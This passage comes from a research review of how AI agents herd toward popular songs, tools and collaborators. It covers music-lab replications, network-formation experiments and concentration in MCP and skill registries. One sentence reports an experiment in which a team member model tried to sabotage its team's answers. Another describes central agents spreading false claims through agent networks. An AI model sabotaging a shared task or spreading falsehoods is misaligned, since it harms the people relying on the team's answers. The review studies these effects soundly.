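### The same experiment with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji, Chen and Macy kept the parallel worlds but replaced the visitors with AI agents. Each agent was a fresh run of a model, with an invented listener's age, gender, country and favourite genres in its prompt. For each of 13 models, they created one independent world of 1,440 agents, plus eight weak-influence and eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models.

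The models might have been trained on the original songs, so the researchers used the music generator Suno to create 48 new ones. The agents worked only from text. Each agent saw all the titles, such as "Cactus in the Rain" and "Parking Lot Marquee", and had to choose four. It then read the lyrics of those four, about 150 words each, and decided which to recommend to others. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

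In the influence worlds, agents saw the counts both when they picked titles and when they judged the lyrics. Under weak influence, the titles came in a new random order for each agent. Under strong influence, the most recommended song came first, and the prompt mentioned this ordering.

Every recommendation feeds back into the count, so the second premise of the argument about popular tools is true by design. The experiment tests whether agents respond to the counts, whether they respond strongly enough to concentrate choices, and whether the winners are partly arbitrary.

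### Distance from independent choice

To measure how far the counts moved each population from its own independent choices, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a song has share p(i) in an influence world and q(i) in the independent world,

D = the sum of p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i)) over all songs.

D is zero when the two sets of shares are the same. If five weather services each get 20% of independent choices but have shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5% once counts are visible, D is 0.28. The number is easier to read as a power of e. Here e^0.28 is about 1.3, so the average choice went to a service with about 1.3 times its independent share. (The average is geometric. The researchers also added half a recommendation to every song's count, because D would be infinite if a song that nobody chose independently became popular.)

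Divergence (D) can be large while unpredictability (U) stays low, as would happen if visible counts made the same song a runaway hit in every world.

Averaged over the models, D was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, D was 1.62 for the eight non-reasoning models, which means their recommendations typically went to songs whose share was about five times what it was in the independent condition. For the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, D was about 0.5, or 1.6 times the independent share. GPT-5's D was close to the human figure, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was more than eight times the human figure.

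Visible counts also made the outcomes unpredictable. Under strong influence, unpredictability (U) averaged 0.0292 among non-reasoning models. To make two typical worlds match, 70% of the recommendations in one would have had to go to different songs, compared with 7% in the same models' independent worlds. Reasoning models were about half as unpredictable as non-reasoning ones and, on average, slightly more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people, but under weak influence none was.

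A Pólya urn, which has linear feedback, has an expected U of 0.021 if it starts with one ball for each of 48 equally appealing songs. The non-reasoning models were less predictable than that, which suggests an α of 1 or more on this task. However, linear feedback could produce the same spread if songs started with less than one ball's worth of weight, and counts in this experiment did start at zero.

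### Inequality before and after the counts

The models' choices were already concentrated before they saw any counts.

| | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient without counts | 0.187 | 0.528 | 0.395 |
| Increase under weak influence | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.342 |
| Increase under strong influence | 0.311 | 0.194 | 0.443 |

When they could not see one another's choices, agents running on the same model agreed on their favourites far more than people did, even though the agents had varied personas. For reasoning models, this shared preference accounts for most of the final inequality.

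Shared favourites also make it harder to compare kinds of model. At any given α, a market with clear favourites is more predictable than one whose options are about equally appealing. The reasoning models had clearer favourites, so their lower unpredictability doesn't prove that the counts influenced them less.

Unpredictability (U) was higher under strong influence than under weak influence in 12 of the 13 models, but the Gini coefficient was higher in only nine. U can rise without the Gini coefficient rising because two worlds can be equally concentrated on different songs.

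### The first thirty agents

Hashemi and colleagues also asked whether the songs' later shares followed their intrinsic appeal or the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world. The table shows the correlation of later shares with each under strong influence, for people and for eight of the models. The score is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure of capability.

| | Capability score | Correlation with intrinsic appeal | Correlation with first 30 choosers |
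|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, and the other 690 copied it. The final ranking correlated more strongly with the choices of the first 30 agents than with the ranking in the independent world in all 13 models under strong influence and in 12 under weak influence. Without feedback, the independent world should have predicted the final ranking better, because it contained the choices of 1,440 agents.

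Under weak influence, people followed their predecessors much less than the models did, with a correlation of 0.32 for the first 30 choosers and 0.74 for intrinsic appeal. Noise probably explains part of this difference. Thirty Music Lab visitors downloaded about 36 songs in total from a menu of 48, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. A sample of 36 downloads would be a poor predictor even if it had some influence on later visitors.

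### Capability and the newest models

More capable models diverged less from their independent choices. The rank correlation between capability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. More capable models were also less unpredictable relative to their own baselines. With only 13 models, it is hard to tell why, because the most capable ones were also reasoning models and differed from the rest in size and training.

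The pattern is not consistent. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models with a score of 19, but GPT-5 nano's final shares were much further from intrinsic appeal. If the trend continues, the newest models should follow counts less on a task this simple. None of the 13 models is as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which *Lessons from Luck* tested. Hashemi and colleagues expect the same improvement on simple tasks, but warn that harder tasks, conversation between agents and rewards for agreement could make agents more susceptible again.

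### Little sign of self-correction

Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's comparison of earlier and later halves to the models. Among people, the match between popularity and intrinsic appeal improved by 0.14 under weak influence and by 0.085 under strong influence. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Even the more resistant models did not reliably self-correct.

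That may mean that the models' early mistakes were permanent, or just that 720 agents were too few to undo them. Even when α is below 1, early gaps between equally good options close slowly. To halve a gap, the total number of choices has to grow to slightly less than three times its size if α is about one third, as it was for van de Rijt's participants, and to about 14 times its size if α is 0.74, the highest value that Allouah and colleagues measured. A population could therefore be returning to its independent preferences but show almost no movement between the two halves of a short run. Hashemi and colleagues also say that longer sequences could still bring correction.

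Even slow correction makes a difference to a registry with millions of calls a day, but it may come too late to help someone who relies on a tool this year.

### Temperature, list order and longer shortlists

Lowering the temperature of the non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7 changed little. Average divergence rose from 1.62 to 1.75, and U rose slightly. So the cascades did not come from unusually random early choices.

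Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four had a bigger effect. Average divergence across all 13 models fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so choices stayed closer to the songs' intrinsic appeal. Unpredictability in which songs won fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201, and it rose relative to the independent baseline, which fell further.

List order probably explains only a small part of the results. In the independent worlds, most models picked titles about equally often from all 48 positions, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred the top. People preferred the top much more strongly. Some of the human response to strong influence was therefore a response to position, and Hashemi and colleagues argue that they may have understated how much more the models respond to popularity itself than people do.

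In the experiments by Wang and others, by contrast, agents choosing between tools with identical descriptions often strongly preferred certain list positions. Song titles may give a model enough information that it relies less on list order. Visible counts could also make agents pay more attention to the top of the list, which wouldn't show up in the independent worlds. Hashemi and colleagues propose testing this by putting the least recommended songs first.

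### How far the comparison with people holds

The human figures come from the original Music Lab data, as the 2026 experiment included no matched group of people. People listened to the songs and could play as many as they liked, while agents read the lyrics and had to pick four. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. The "nine times" and "four times" figures could therefore reflect these differences in procedure as well as differences between people and agents, and Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark.

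The difference between downloading and recommending may matter most. Someone who downloads a song is going to listen to it, so they have a reason to trust their own taste. An agent recommending a song to strangers has nothing of its own at stake, and it can reasonably treat other recommendations as a hint about what strangers like. At the title stage, it has little other information. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in its written reasoning in every log.

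The comparisons among models, and between each model and its own independent world, don't have these problems, because every model saw the same songs, prompts and conditions. These comparisons show that the models responded to the counts, and that many responded strongly enough to make the winners partly arbitrary.

### From songs to tools

A song recommendation has no right answer, so an agent that follows a bad early choice never learns that it was bad. But a tool can return an error or a wrong forecast. If agents notice these failures and act on them, inferior tools should lose their lead sooner than inferior songs.

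This safeguard works only if the tools differ in quality. When five weather services are equally good, trying them gives an agent no reason to leave the leader. Use could then stay concentrated on a tool that leads by luck, even if failures protect users from bad ones.

Even when one option is better, agents may not gather enough evidence to identify it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model choose one of two other agents to answer arithmetic questions in each of 50 rounds. One agent answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each agent and how often that agent had been right. In 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that gives extra credit to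 less-tested options mostly ended up with the better agent.

Visible failures can cause lock-in instead of ending it. Suppose a chooser tries each agent once and from then on always uses the one with the higher success rate. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better agent gets its first question wrong and the worse one gets its first question right. The chooser then never switches, because the better agent's success rate stays at zero and the worse one's can never fall to zero.

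Choosing the worse agent meant only about five fewer correct answers in 50 rounds, and the two agents were hard to tell apart. Even after 25 trials of each, there would be about a one-in-four chance of ranking them wrongly or as equal. The models' more serious failing was stopping their search so early. The models also chose alone and saw no popularity counts, so the experiment concerns learning from failure, not the influence of other agents.

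Models do better when a record of failures already exists. In *Lessons from Luck*, the model saw a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool, with success rates of 80 to 93% for one and 50 to 70% for the other. The newest models never abandoned the better tool after one unlucky failure. But they didn't have to gather the evidence themselves, and the test didn't run any tools. Together, the two experiments suggest that failures could counteract a tool's popularity if agents had access to pooled records of success, but might not if each agent had to learn from a handful of its own calls.

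Other differences between songs and tools could weaken or strengthen the rich-get-richer effect. Tool descriptions contain more information than song titles, so the counts should have less influence. The song counts rose after every recommendation, whereas a registry's install counts may barely change when an agent makes thousands of calls. But a registry search hides nearly all the options, and van de Rijt found lock-in among people only after restricting what they could see. Real ecosystems also mix agents running different models, while each population here used only one. A mixture would have less uniform preferences, but an early lead could still grow if most of the models followed the same counts.

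### An experiment with tools

An equivalent test would need several copies of one registry, with all counts starting at zero, plus a copy without counts to measure intrinsic appeal. Some groups of tools should be interchangeable and others should differ in quality by a known amount, to separate the effects of luck and quality. The agents would have to run the tools and see the results. The counts should rise with installs in some copies and with calls in others, since real registries usually show only installs. The experimenters would show the counts beside the tools in one condition, use them to build the shortlist in another, and do both in a third.

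Such an experiment could be much smaller than the song experiment. With five interchangeable tools and 1,000 agents per world, two worlds without feedback or shared favourites would differ by about 1.4 points per tool, whereas the difference calculated earlier for α = 1 was 18 points. Eight worlds would be enough to distinguish these two cases. Measuring self-correction would take much longer runs, especially if α were close to 1. Including mixed populations and a group of human developers doing the same tasks would fill two of the gaps in the song experiment.

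Nobody appears to have published this experiment. A 2025 study by Wu and others, which Hashemi and colleagues review, comes fairly close. Models made choices on a question-and-answer platform, with and without accumulating popularity counts. The counts reinforced existing preferences and shifted choices towards options that others favoured. The tests of popularity claims and review counts cover an agent's single choice between listings, and Choi and colleagues cover what one agent learns from failures. None of these studies has many agents build up a tool's popularity together while also finding out whether it works.

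## Agents choosing collaborators: does prominence follow ability?

Agents choose other agents as well as tools. An orchestrator assigns each part of a job, and agents that work together decide whose messages to read. Ideally, the most connected agents are also the most able (capability-aligned prominence). In capability-misaligned prominence, weaker agents hold the central positions. Experiments have produced both. Language models readily connect to agents that already have many connections, and larger models tended to become central when agents differed only in their model. But a role written into an agent's prompt could affect its position more than the model it ran on.

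### Choosing by number of connections

In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) had language models grow social networks of 200 members, adding one member at a time. Each newcomer saw a list of each existing member's connections and picked one member to connect with. The prompt didn't give the total number of connections for each member, so the model had to work out from the lists who was well connected.

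If newcomers chose at random, the 20 best-connected members out of 200 would get 10% of new links. Every model favoured well-connected members more than that. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 had a moderate preference, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the single best-connected member so often that their networks looked star-shaped. GPT-3.5's preference was stronger at lower temperatures.

The power laws fitted to the finished networks are less informative. In the journal version, *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2025) interpret a larger exponent as a sign of stronger hubs in one comparison and of more evenly spread connections in another. In a star network, every node except the hub has only one connection, so the fitted exponent can be large even though the hub is connected to every other node.

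Names can also create hubs. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (*Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 agents random three-character names and either showed or hid how many connections each one had. In half of the simulations, they also reshuffled the names at every step so that no agent could benefit from an attractive one.

| | Connection counts shown | Connection counts hidden |
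|---|---|---|
| Names fixed | Nearly all links go to a few hubs | Some members with attractive names gain many links |
| Names reshuffled | Power law, with older members better connected | Close to a random network |

When the counts were hidden and the names stayed fixed, the hubs came from a shared preference for certain strings of letters, without any feedback. With reshuffled names and visible counts, De Marzo and colleagues estimated that attachment was roughly linear (α of about 1). But their power law had an exponent of 1.93, which gives a heavier tail than the exponent of 3 in Barabási and Albert's linear model, so the true feedback may have been somewhat stronger.

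In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) gave each newcomer a random list of 10 or 50 existing members with their numbers of connections, and had it choose between two and five of them. The four models, which included Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, almost always picked the best-connected members on the list, a much steeper response than linear attachment. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert point out that the models may simply have used the only information they had. The study did not control for names.

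Showing newcomers random lists of members limits how large a hub can grow, however strongly agents favor well-connected members. Suppose one member leads from the start and every newcomer who sees it connects to it. As the network grows, the leader appears on a smaller fraction of the lists. By the time there are 1,500 members, it has about 220 connections if each list contains 50 names and about 60 if each contains 10. If everyone could see everyone, it would have nearly 1,500. A hub's size therefore depends as much on which agents a directory shows as on how agents choose among them.

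### When agents know more than a count

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then added one attribute to each profile, such as age group, education or political orientation. The models had been choosing almost entirely by popularity, but now they favoured members who shared the newcomer's attribute. The researchers measured this with an assortativity coefficient, which is 0 when links are unrelated to the attribute and 1 when they join only members who share it. The coefficient exceeded 0.95 for political orientation in some cases, and for GPT-4o mini it was close to 1 on nearly every attribute.

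Some preferences ran mostly in one direction. Members without a college degree connected to members with one more often than the reverse, and male members connected to female members more often than female members connected to male ones. Members with a degree and female members ended up with more connections on average. Prominence in these networks therefore followed demographic labels, and the agents had no task at which one could have been better than another.

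Papachristou and Yuan measured the balance between popularity and similarity in real networks. They took a person's place in a network, removed one of that person's contacts, and asked a model to choose a new contact from a short list that included the old one. In their statistical model, the chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to

(connections)^α × (similarity)^h × (contacts in common)^c.

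The first exponent corresponds only approximately to α in the growth models, because Papachristou and Yuan rescaled the variables before fitting. The table shows their estimates at a temperature of 0.5.

| Model | Friendships at Caltech | Phone calls in Andorra | Contacts within a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.54 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
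| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.04 |

(The estimate for GPT-4 on the phone network could be due to chance.)

The same model can be well below the threshold of 1 in one setting and above it in another. The agents mostly looked for similar people among students but preferred people unlike themselves in the company, where their stated reasons suggest that subordinates wanted to connect with managers. Having many contacts may have served partly as a sign of seniority. An agent choosing a contractor is arguably closer to the company setting, but none of these experiments asked agents to delegate a job.

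In a survey for the journal version, about 100 people in each of two settings chose among three profiles. Popularity, similarity and shared contacts had the same order of importance in their choices as in the models'. But the models were more consistent from one choice to the next, so a population of agents running on one model would favor the same kinds of collaborators more reliably than a crowd of people would.

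### A network built from sales pitches

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave agents a reason to choose collaborators by ability. Each agent had to answer a question that required five snippets of text but had only one of them, so it needed information from other agents. In one task, the agents pooled evidence to answer questions about old books. In the other, they debated questions such as whether language apps can make someone fluent, and another model graded the answers.

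Every network began with four unconnected agents, two of each type. The types differed in the model they ran on, the role in their prompt, or both. At each step, a program that Zhang and Krishnamurthy call the administrator picked one of three events:

1. A new agent joined and pitched its services to existing agents (25% of steps).
2. A new agent joined and heard pitches from existing agents (25%).
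3. Nobody joined, and existing agents pitched to one another (50%).

Each event included three pitches. In each one, the sender wrote a paragraph explaining why the receiver should work with it. The receiver saw this paragraph and the sender's snippet, role and model name. The receiver could reject the offer or grant the sender up to 100 tokens, up to three extra rounds of conversation and a level of reasoning effort from 0 to 3.

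These three grants became the weights of the connection. The administrator scaled them so that each step added one unit of each resource to the network, which kept one very generous receiver from dominating the totals. For example, if the three senders in a step received 60, 30 and 10 tokens, their connections gained token weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 steps, a network had about 54 agents on average.

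The arrows in this network run from the agent that supplies information to the agent that uses it. The earlier arrows ran the other way, from agents to the weather services they used. Here, an agent has a lot of outgoing weight when other agents use its information heavily.

### Why the types settle at fixed shares

The administrator chose among existing agents in two steps. It first drew a type, with a probability that rose with the type's accumulated weight, and then picked an agent of that type at random. Every agent also added a baseline of 1.5 to its type's chances, so a rarely chosen type could still be drawn.

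Take Explainers and Verifiers as the two types, and let s be the Explainers' share of all outgoing weight so far. Each step adds three units of weight and, on average, half an agent, which brings a baseline of 0.75. In the long run, the chance that an existing sender is an Explainer is therefore

b = 0.1 + 0.8s.

About 80% of the draw depends on past prominence and 20% on the number of agents of each type.

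The Explainers' expected share of the attention handed out at the next step has one line for each event:

p × r × [a × w_EE + (1 − a) × w_VE]
+ q × b × [r × w_EE + (1 − r) × w_VE]
+ (1 − p − q) × b × [a × w_EE + (1 − a) × w_VE].

Here p and q are the chances of the two events in which someone joins, r is the chance that a newcomer is an Explainer, and a is the chance that an existing receiver is one. w_VE is the average weight Verifiers give to Explainers, and w_EE is the average weight Explainers give to one another.

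If receivers treat both types alike, every w is 1 and the expression reduces to 0.2 + 0.6s. If explainers hold 80% of past attention, they get 68% of the next step's, so their share falls. If they hold 30%, they get 38%, so their share rises. The only stable share is 50%. The gap between the explainers' share and 50% closes at the same rate as under an α of 0.6 in the simpler growth models, so the total number of steps must grow nearly sixfold to halve it.

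If agents stopped joining and the baseline were zero, the next step's expected share would equal s. This case is a Pólya urn, in which early draws permanently affect the final shares. Newcomers and the baseline keep adding attention that doesn't depend on the past, which gradually removes the effect of early luck.

A type that receivers prefer has a higher stable share, but Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that under certain conditions the shares still converge to a single value. Two runs with the same models and prompts would then end with the same type in the lead, whichever type had the better start. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's version of the equation, fitted to agents' decisions, predicted the types' shares over 100 steps with an average error of about 10% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and 11% for two Gemini models.

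The proof assumes a single stable equilibrium and gives a condition that would guarantee one. With the experiment's settings, the condition requires every average weight to be below 0.625. This is impossible, since each step hands out a full unit of every resource and the weights must average about 1. The condition is stricter than necessary, as the case of equal treatment shows, so a single equilibrium is still plausible in these networks, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

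The result also applies only to types of agent. It predicts how much attention Explainers get in total, but not whether that attention goes to one Explainer or to 20. Someone worried about dependence on a particular provider would need to know how attention is divided among individual agents.

### Larger models and favoured roles

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence as its outgoing weight divided by its incoming weight. If Explainers supply 60% of the information and receive 40%, their influence is 1.5 and the Verifiers' is about 0.67.

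When the types differed only in their model, the larger or newer one generally had more influence. GPT-4.1 outranked GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash outranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B outranked Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the gap varied with the task. Proprietary models also generally outranked open ones, although the open models from Qwen and Mistral had only 4 and 8 billion parameters.

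This is capability-aligned prominence, but it doesn't show that the agents recognised good work. The receiver's prompt included the name of the sender's model and an instruction to favour agents the receiver judged reliable. A receiver could have inferred from the word "mini" that a model was weaker. The larger models may also have written more persuasive pitches. Hiding the model names or giving both types of model the same pitches could test these explanations.

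An agent's role strongly affected its influence even when every agent ran on the same model. Explainers gained more influence than Verifiers, Proponents more than Opponents, and Comprehensive Analysts more than Selective Analysts. This happened with both Gemini 3.5 Flash and a GPT model.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then ran the less influential roles (Verifiers, Opponents and Selective Analysts) on Gemini 3.5 Flash and the favoured roles on a weaker Gemini model. The favoured roles typically still had more influence. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep qualified people from senior positions.

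Part of the gap may come from a normal division of labour. A Verifier reads and checks claims, so it should receive more than it sends. Putting the strongest model in that role could be sensible, yet the model would still score as disadvantaged on the ratio of outgoing to incoming weight. Whether this is harmful depends on how the network affects the answers.

### What central agents spread

To test this, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on 50 questions. They recorded what fraction of agents gave a correct answer in each round and what fraction stated something false.

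In the capability-aligned networks, correct answers became more common and false claims less common over the rounds. The reverse happened in the misaligned networks. A false claim spread faster and reached more of the network when it began with a central agent than when it began at the edge, where it often stayed. True evidence also spread further when it began with a central agent.

All the agents in this test ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the two cases differed in whether the central agents had reliable information, not in whether they had a larger model. The agents' own choices of whom to listen to could produce a network in which errors spread, even though the agents could discuss the question for several rounds. This finding is more useful than the unsurprising one that well-connected agents spread what they know and do harm when they are wrong.

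Open discussion can have the opposite problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a question for four rounds and then take a majority vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member in relative terms. If the best member got 80 questions right, the team would get between 47 and 75.

The teams did badly even when the prompt told them which member was the expert. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams lost more of the expert's advantage. Voting may add to the problem, since an expert who persuades nobody has only one vote in four. But because the teams compromised, they suffered little damage when one member tried to sabotage them.

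For a team to benefit fully from making its most capable agent prominent, the other agents must also give that agent's view more weight. Averaging everyone's opinions reduces both the benefit of a good central agent and the harm of a bad one. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, by contrast, agents could give some sources far more tokens and rounds than others, so central agents had more power to help or mislead.

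### Weakening the asymmetry

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also tried to reduce the favoured type's influence. Whenever a Verifier granted weight to an Explainer, they subtracted a fixed amount β from each of the three resources, stopping at zero. With β at 0.2, a scaled weight of 0.7 became 0.5 and one of 0.1 became 0. Other connections kept their original weights.

As β rose and the leaders' influence fell, the share of correct answers increased modestly in the misaligned networks, where the leaders were unreliable, and gradually declined in the aligned ones, where they were the better source. The quality of debate answers followed the same pattern, with Proponents and Opponents in place of Explainers and Verifiers.

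Someone running such a network would need to know which case applied before changing β, and so would have to measure the agents' reliability separately from their prominence. The test also provides little evidence about weaker feedback in general, because β reduces what one named type can send to another and would affect an Explainer with no connections just as it affects a hub.

### How much of the feedback is built in

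The administrator's rule is the most serious problem with reading these networks as evidence of rich-get-richer choices. Under it, prominent types appear as candidates more often, so they would gain more connections even if every receiver decided at random. The receiver's prompt contains no connection counts, so a receiver can prefer Explainers or a persuasive pitch, but it can't prefer an agent for being popular. The direct feedback from past prominence to new connections therefore comes from the administrator, and the agents contribute a steady preference for one type.

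Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that both visibility and the agents' decisions shape the hierarchy. They defend the rule by arguing that no agent can practically examine every other agent, and that prominent ones are easier to notice.

A simplified calculation shows how much the rule adds. It assumes that all receivers accept every pitch and give Explainers a fixed multiple of the weight they give Verifiers. The table compares the Explainers' long-run share of attention under the administrator's rule with their share if the administrator drew both types equally often.

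| Weight granted to Explainers relative to Verifiers | Types drawn equally often | Types drawn by prominence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as much | 58% | 69% |
| Four times as much | 66% | 78% |

The rule doesn't create a lasting gap when receivers are indifferent. When they have a preference, the rule more than doubles the gap in the second row and nearly doubles it in the third. The direction of the results, such as Explainers ahead of Verifiers, can therefore be evidence of what agents prefer, but much of the size of the gaps comes from the experimental design.

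Zhang and Krishnamurthy also point to how unevenly connections are spread across agents, which doesn't match a random graph. But in a growing network, older agents have had more chances to connect. A better comparison would be a growing network in which the administrator draws candidates evenly and receivers choose at random.

Other experiments show that models can reinforce popularity through their own choices. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert drew their lists at random, so popular members were no more likely than others to appear, but the models still chose them when they did. In the journal version of their study, Papachristou and Yuan replaced random lists with the top suggestions of a recommendation system that took popularity into account. The models mostly weighed popularity, similarity and shared contacts as before, but the recommendations strengthened whichever factor was already dominant,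 which in the company network was usually popularity.

The two kinds of feedback can cross the threshold together even if neither would alone. Suppose a directory shows agents with probability proportional to past use raised to the power 0.7, and clients choose from a shortlist of five with an α of 0.5. Among agents with similar levels of use, the combined strength is about 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1. The clients' α is multiplied by four-fifths because each agent makes up a fifth of the shortlist it competes in. A small lead would then grow, though it would fade under either rule alone.

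### Exposure in real directories

Among real directories, ClawHub's old search gave a bonus for downloads and Salesforce's marketplace uses ratings in its rankings, both of which resemble the administrator's rule. The Amazon-hosted registry includes evaluation scores, which at least let a client choose by measured ability.

A directory can also be designed to reward reliability. *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) proposes a centrally run network in which agents assess their neighbours and the resulting reputations determine who gains connections. This is still preferential attachment, but it is meant to give truthful agents more influence, and it worked as intended in simulations with Llama 3.1 8B. The method depends on agents recognising when a neighbour is wrong.

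Real directories also differ from the experiment because they rank individual listings. The administrator boosted a whole type and then picked at random within it, so an Explainer with an early lead was no more likely to appear than any other Explainer. A directory that sorts listings by past use favors the specific agents that were used before. The finding that early luck fades between types therefore doesn't carry over to two similar agents competing in a directory.

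The closest thing to a live test is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers its first twelve days, with 15,083 active accounts. The Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts but 0.992 for upvotes, as unequal as if fewer than 1% of accounts split all the upvotes equally. Accounts that joined early collected more upvotes, but the comparison doesn't correct for the extra time they had. Account checks were also weak, so people may have run some of the accounts.

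The accounts at the top may not have stayed there. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which covers nearly the same period, found no persistent "supernodes", accounts that stayed central to the network from day to day. Attention can be very concentrated at any moment and still move between accounts, which would make lasting dependence on any one account less likely.

It is harder to tell whether the popular accounts were any good. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between an account's followers and its karma, a reputation score, and treats karma as a sign of trust. But if karma comes from other users' votes, as it does on similar forums, the correlation is only between two measures of popularity. Testing whether prominence follows ability would require giving popular and unpopular agents the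 same tasks and comparing their results.

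## How concentrated agent ecosystems are, and what else could explain it

A few tools are far ahead of the rest in most public counts. The top tenth of MCP servers has 88% of the GitHub stars and, depending on the download site, 75% or 93% of the downloads. A rich-get-richer process would produce this pattern, but so could differences in quality, preferences that similar models share, or defaults that large companies set. Most of these counts record what human developers starred or installed, not what agents call.

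### Stars and downloads

In 2025, Rosenblat and colleagues looked up the stars of 2,874 MCP servers from the directory PulseMCP. The top ten had 45.7% of the total. Browser Use, which lets an agent operate a web browser, had 61,000 stars, more than three times as many as Playwright, a Microsoft server for similar work.

Stein's data run to February 2026 and include downloads from npm and PyPI, the main sites where programmers get JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download records. On npm, 13 servers accounted for 79.3% of downloads.

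Skills are less concentrated. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) uses the download count of every skill on ClawHub on 22 June 2026. The registry had nearly doubled in three months to 65,175 skills.

| Count | Share of the top 1% (per cent) | Share of the top 10% (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars, MCP servers | not reported | 88.3 |
| npm downloads, MCP servers | 79.3 | 93.1 |
| PyPI downloads, MCP servers | 42.9 | 74.5 |
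| ClawHub downloads, skills | 21.4 | 46.9 |

These totals give a maximum for the effective number, reached if all the servers within a bracket, such as the top 1%, have equal shares. The maximum is 44 for stars, 21 for npm and 66 for PyPI. For ClawHub it is about 11,500, so the published figures are compatible with downloads spread over thousands of skills.

ClawHub's download counter may make the registry look more equal than it is. The less popular half of its skills average about 360 downloads each, yet 78% of all skills have neither a star nor a comment. Some of those downloads may come from security scanners and mirrors that copy every listing. If 200 of each skill's downloads came from such programs, removing them would raise the Gini coefficient from 0.53 to 0.67.

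### What the counts leave out

Starring a project takes one click, and sellers offer stars in bulk. A project keeps its stars after people stop using it, and if a project older than MCP later added a server, its count includes the stars it already had. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that stars don't measure downloads or necessarily even popularity. The star figures therefore reflect developers' attention, and they could look the same even if agents had no preferences.

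Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they can overstate or understate it. A test system that reinstalls a server before every run can add thousands of downloads, and using a server that its provider hosts remotely adds none. Stein also warns that misclassifying a few heavily used servers could change the results, because they account for so much of the total.

Most public counters are also cumulative. If service A gets 10,000 downloads a month for a year and then none, while service B gets 5,000 a month throughout, A's total stays ahead of B's for a year after A's downloads stop.

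Differences in age can even reverse the apparent link between a skill's downloads and whether it stays listed. Xiong and Zhang checked which of the June skills were still listed in July. Skills with more downloads were more likely to remain across the whole registry, but less likely to remain among skills created by 20 March. Nearly all skills stayed listed, so this was hardly a test of quality, but it is a reason to compare skills only with others of the same age.

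Composio's *Agents @ Work* (2026) summarises a sample of calls that agents made to apps through the company's own service. In mid-November, communication apps received more than 40% of these calls and developer tools less than 5%, whereas software and IT tools account for about 90% of downloads in Stein's data. The two datasets cover different users, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that downloads are a poor guide to calls.

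Many of these calls also involve no choice of provider. If a user's email is in Gmail, an agent has to use Gmail to read it. Composio publishes rankings and broad bands instead of exact shares, so outsiders can't calculate an effective number for individual apps. The company warns that a high rank means agents used an app a lot, not that the app is better.

### Attention on Moltbook

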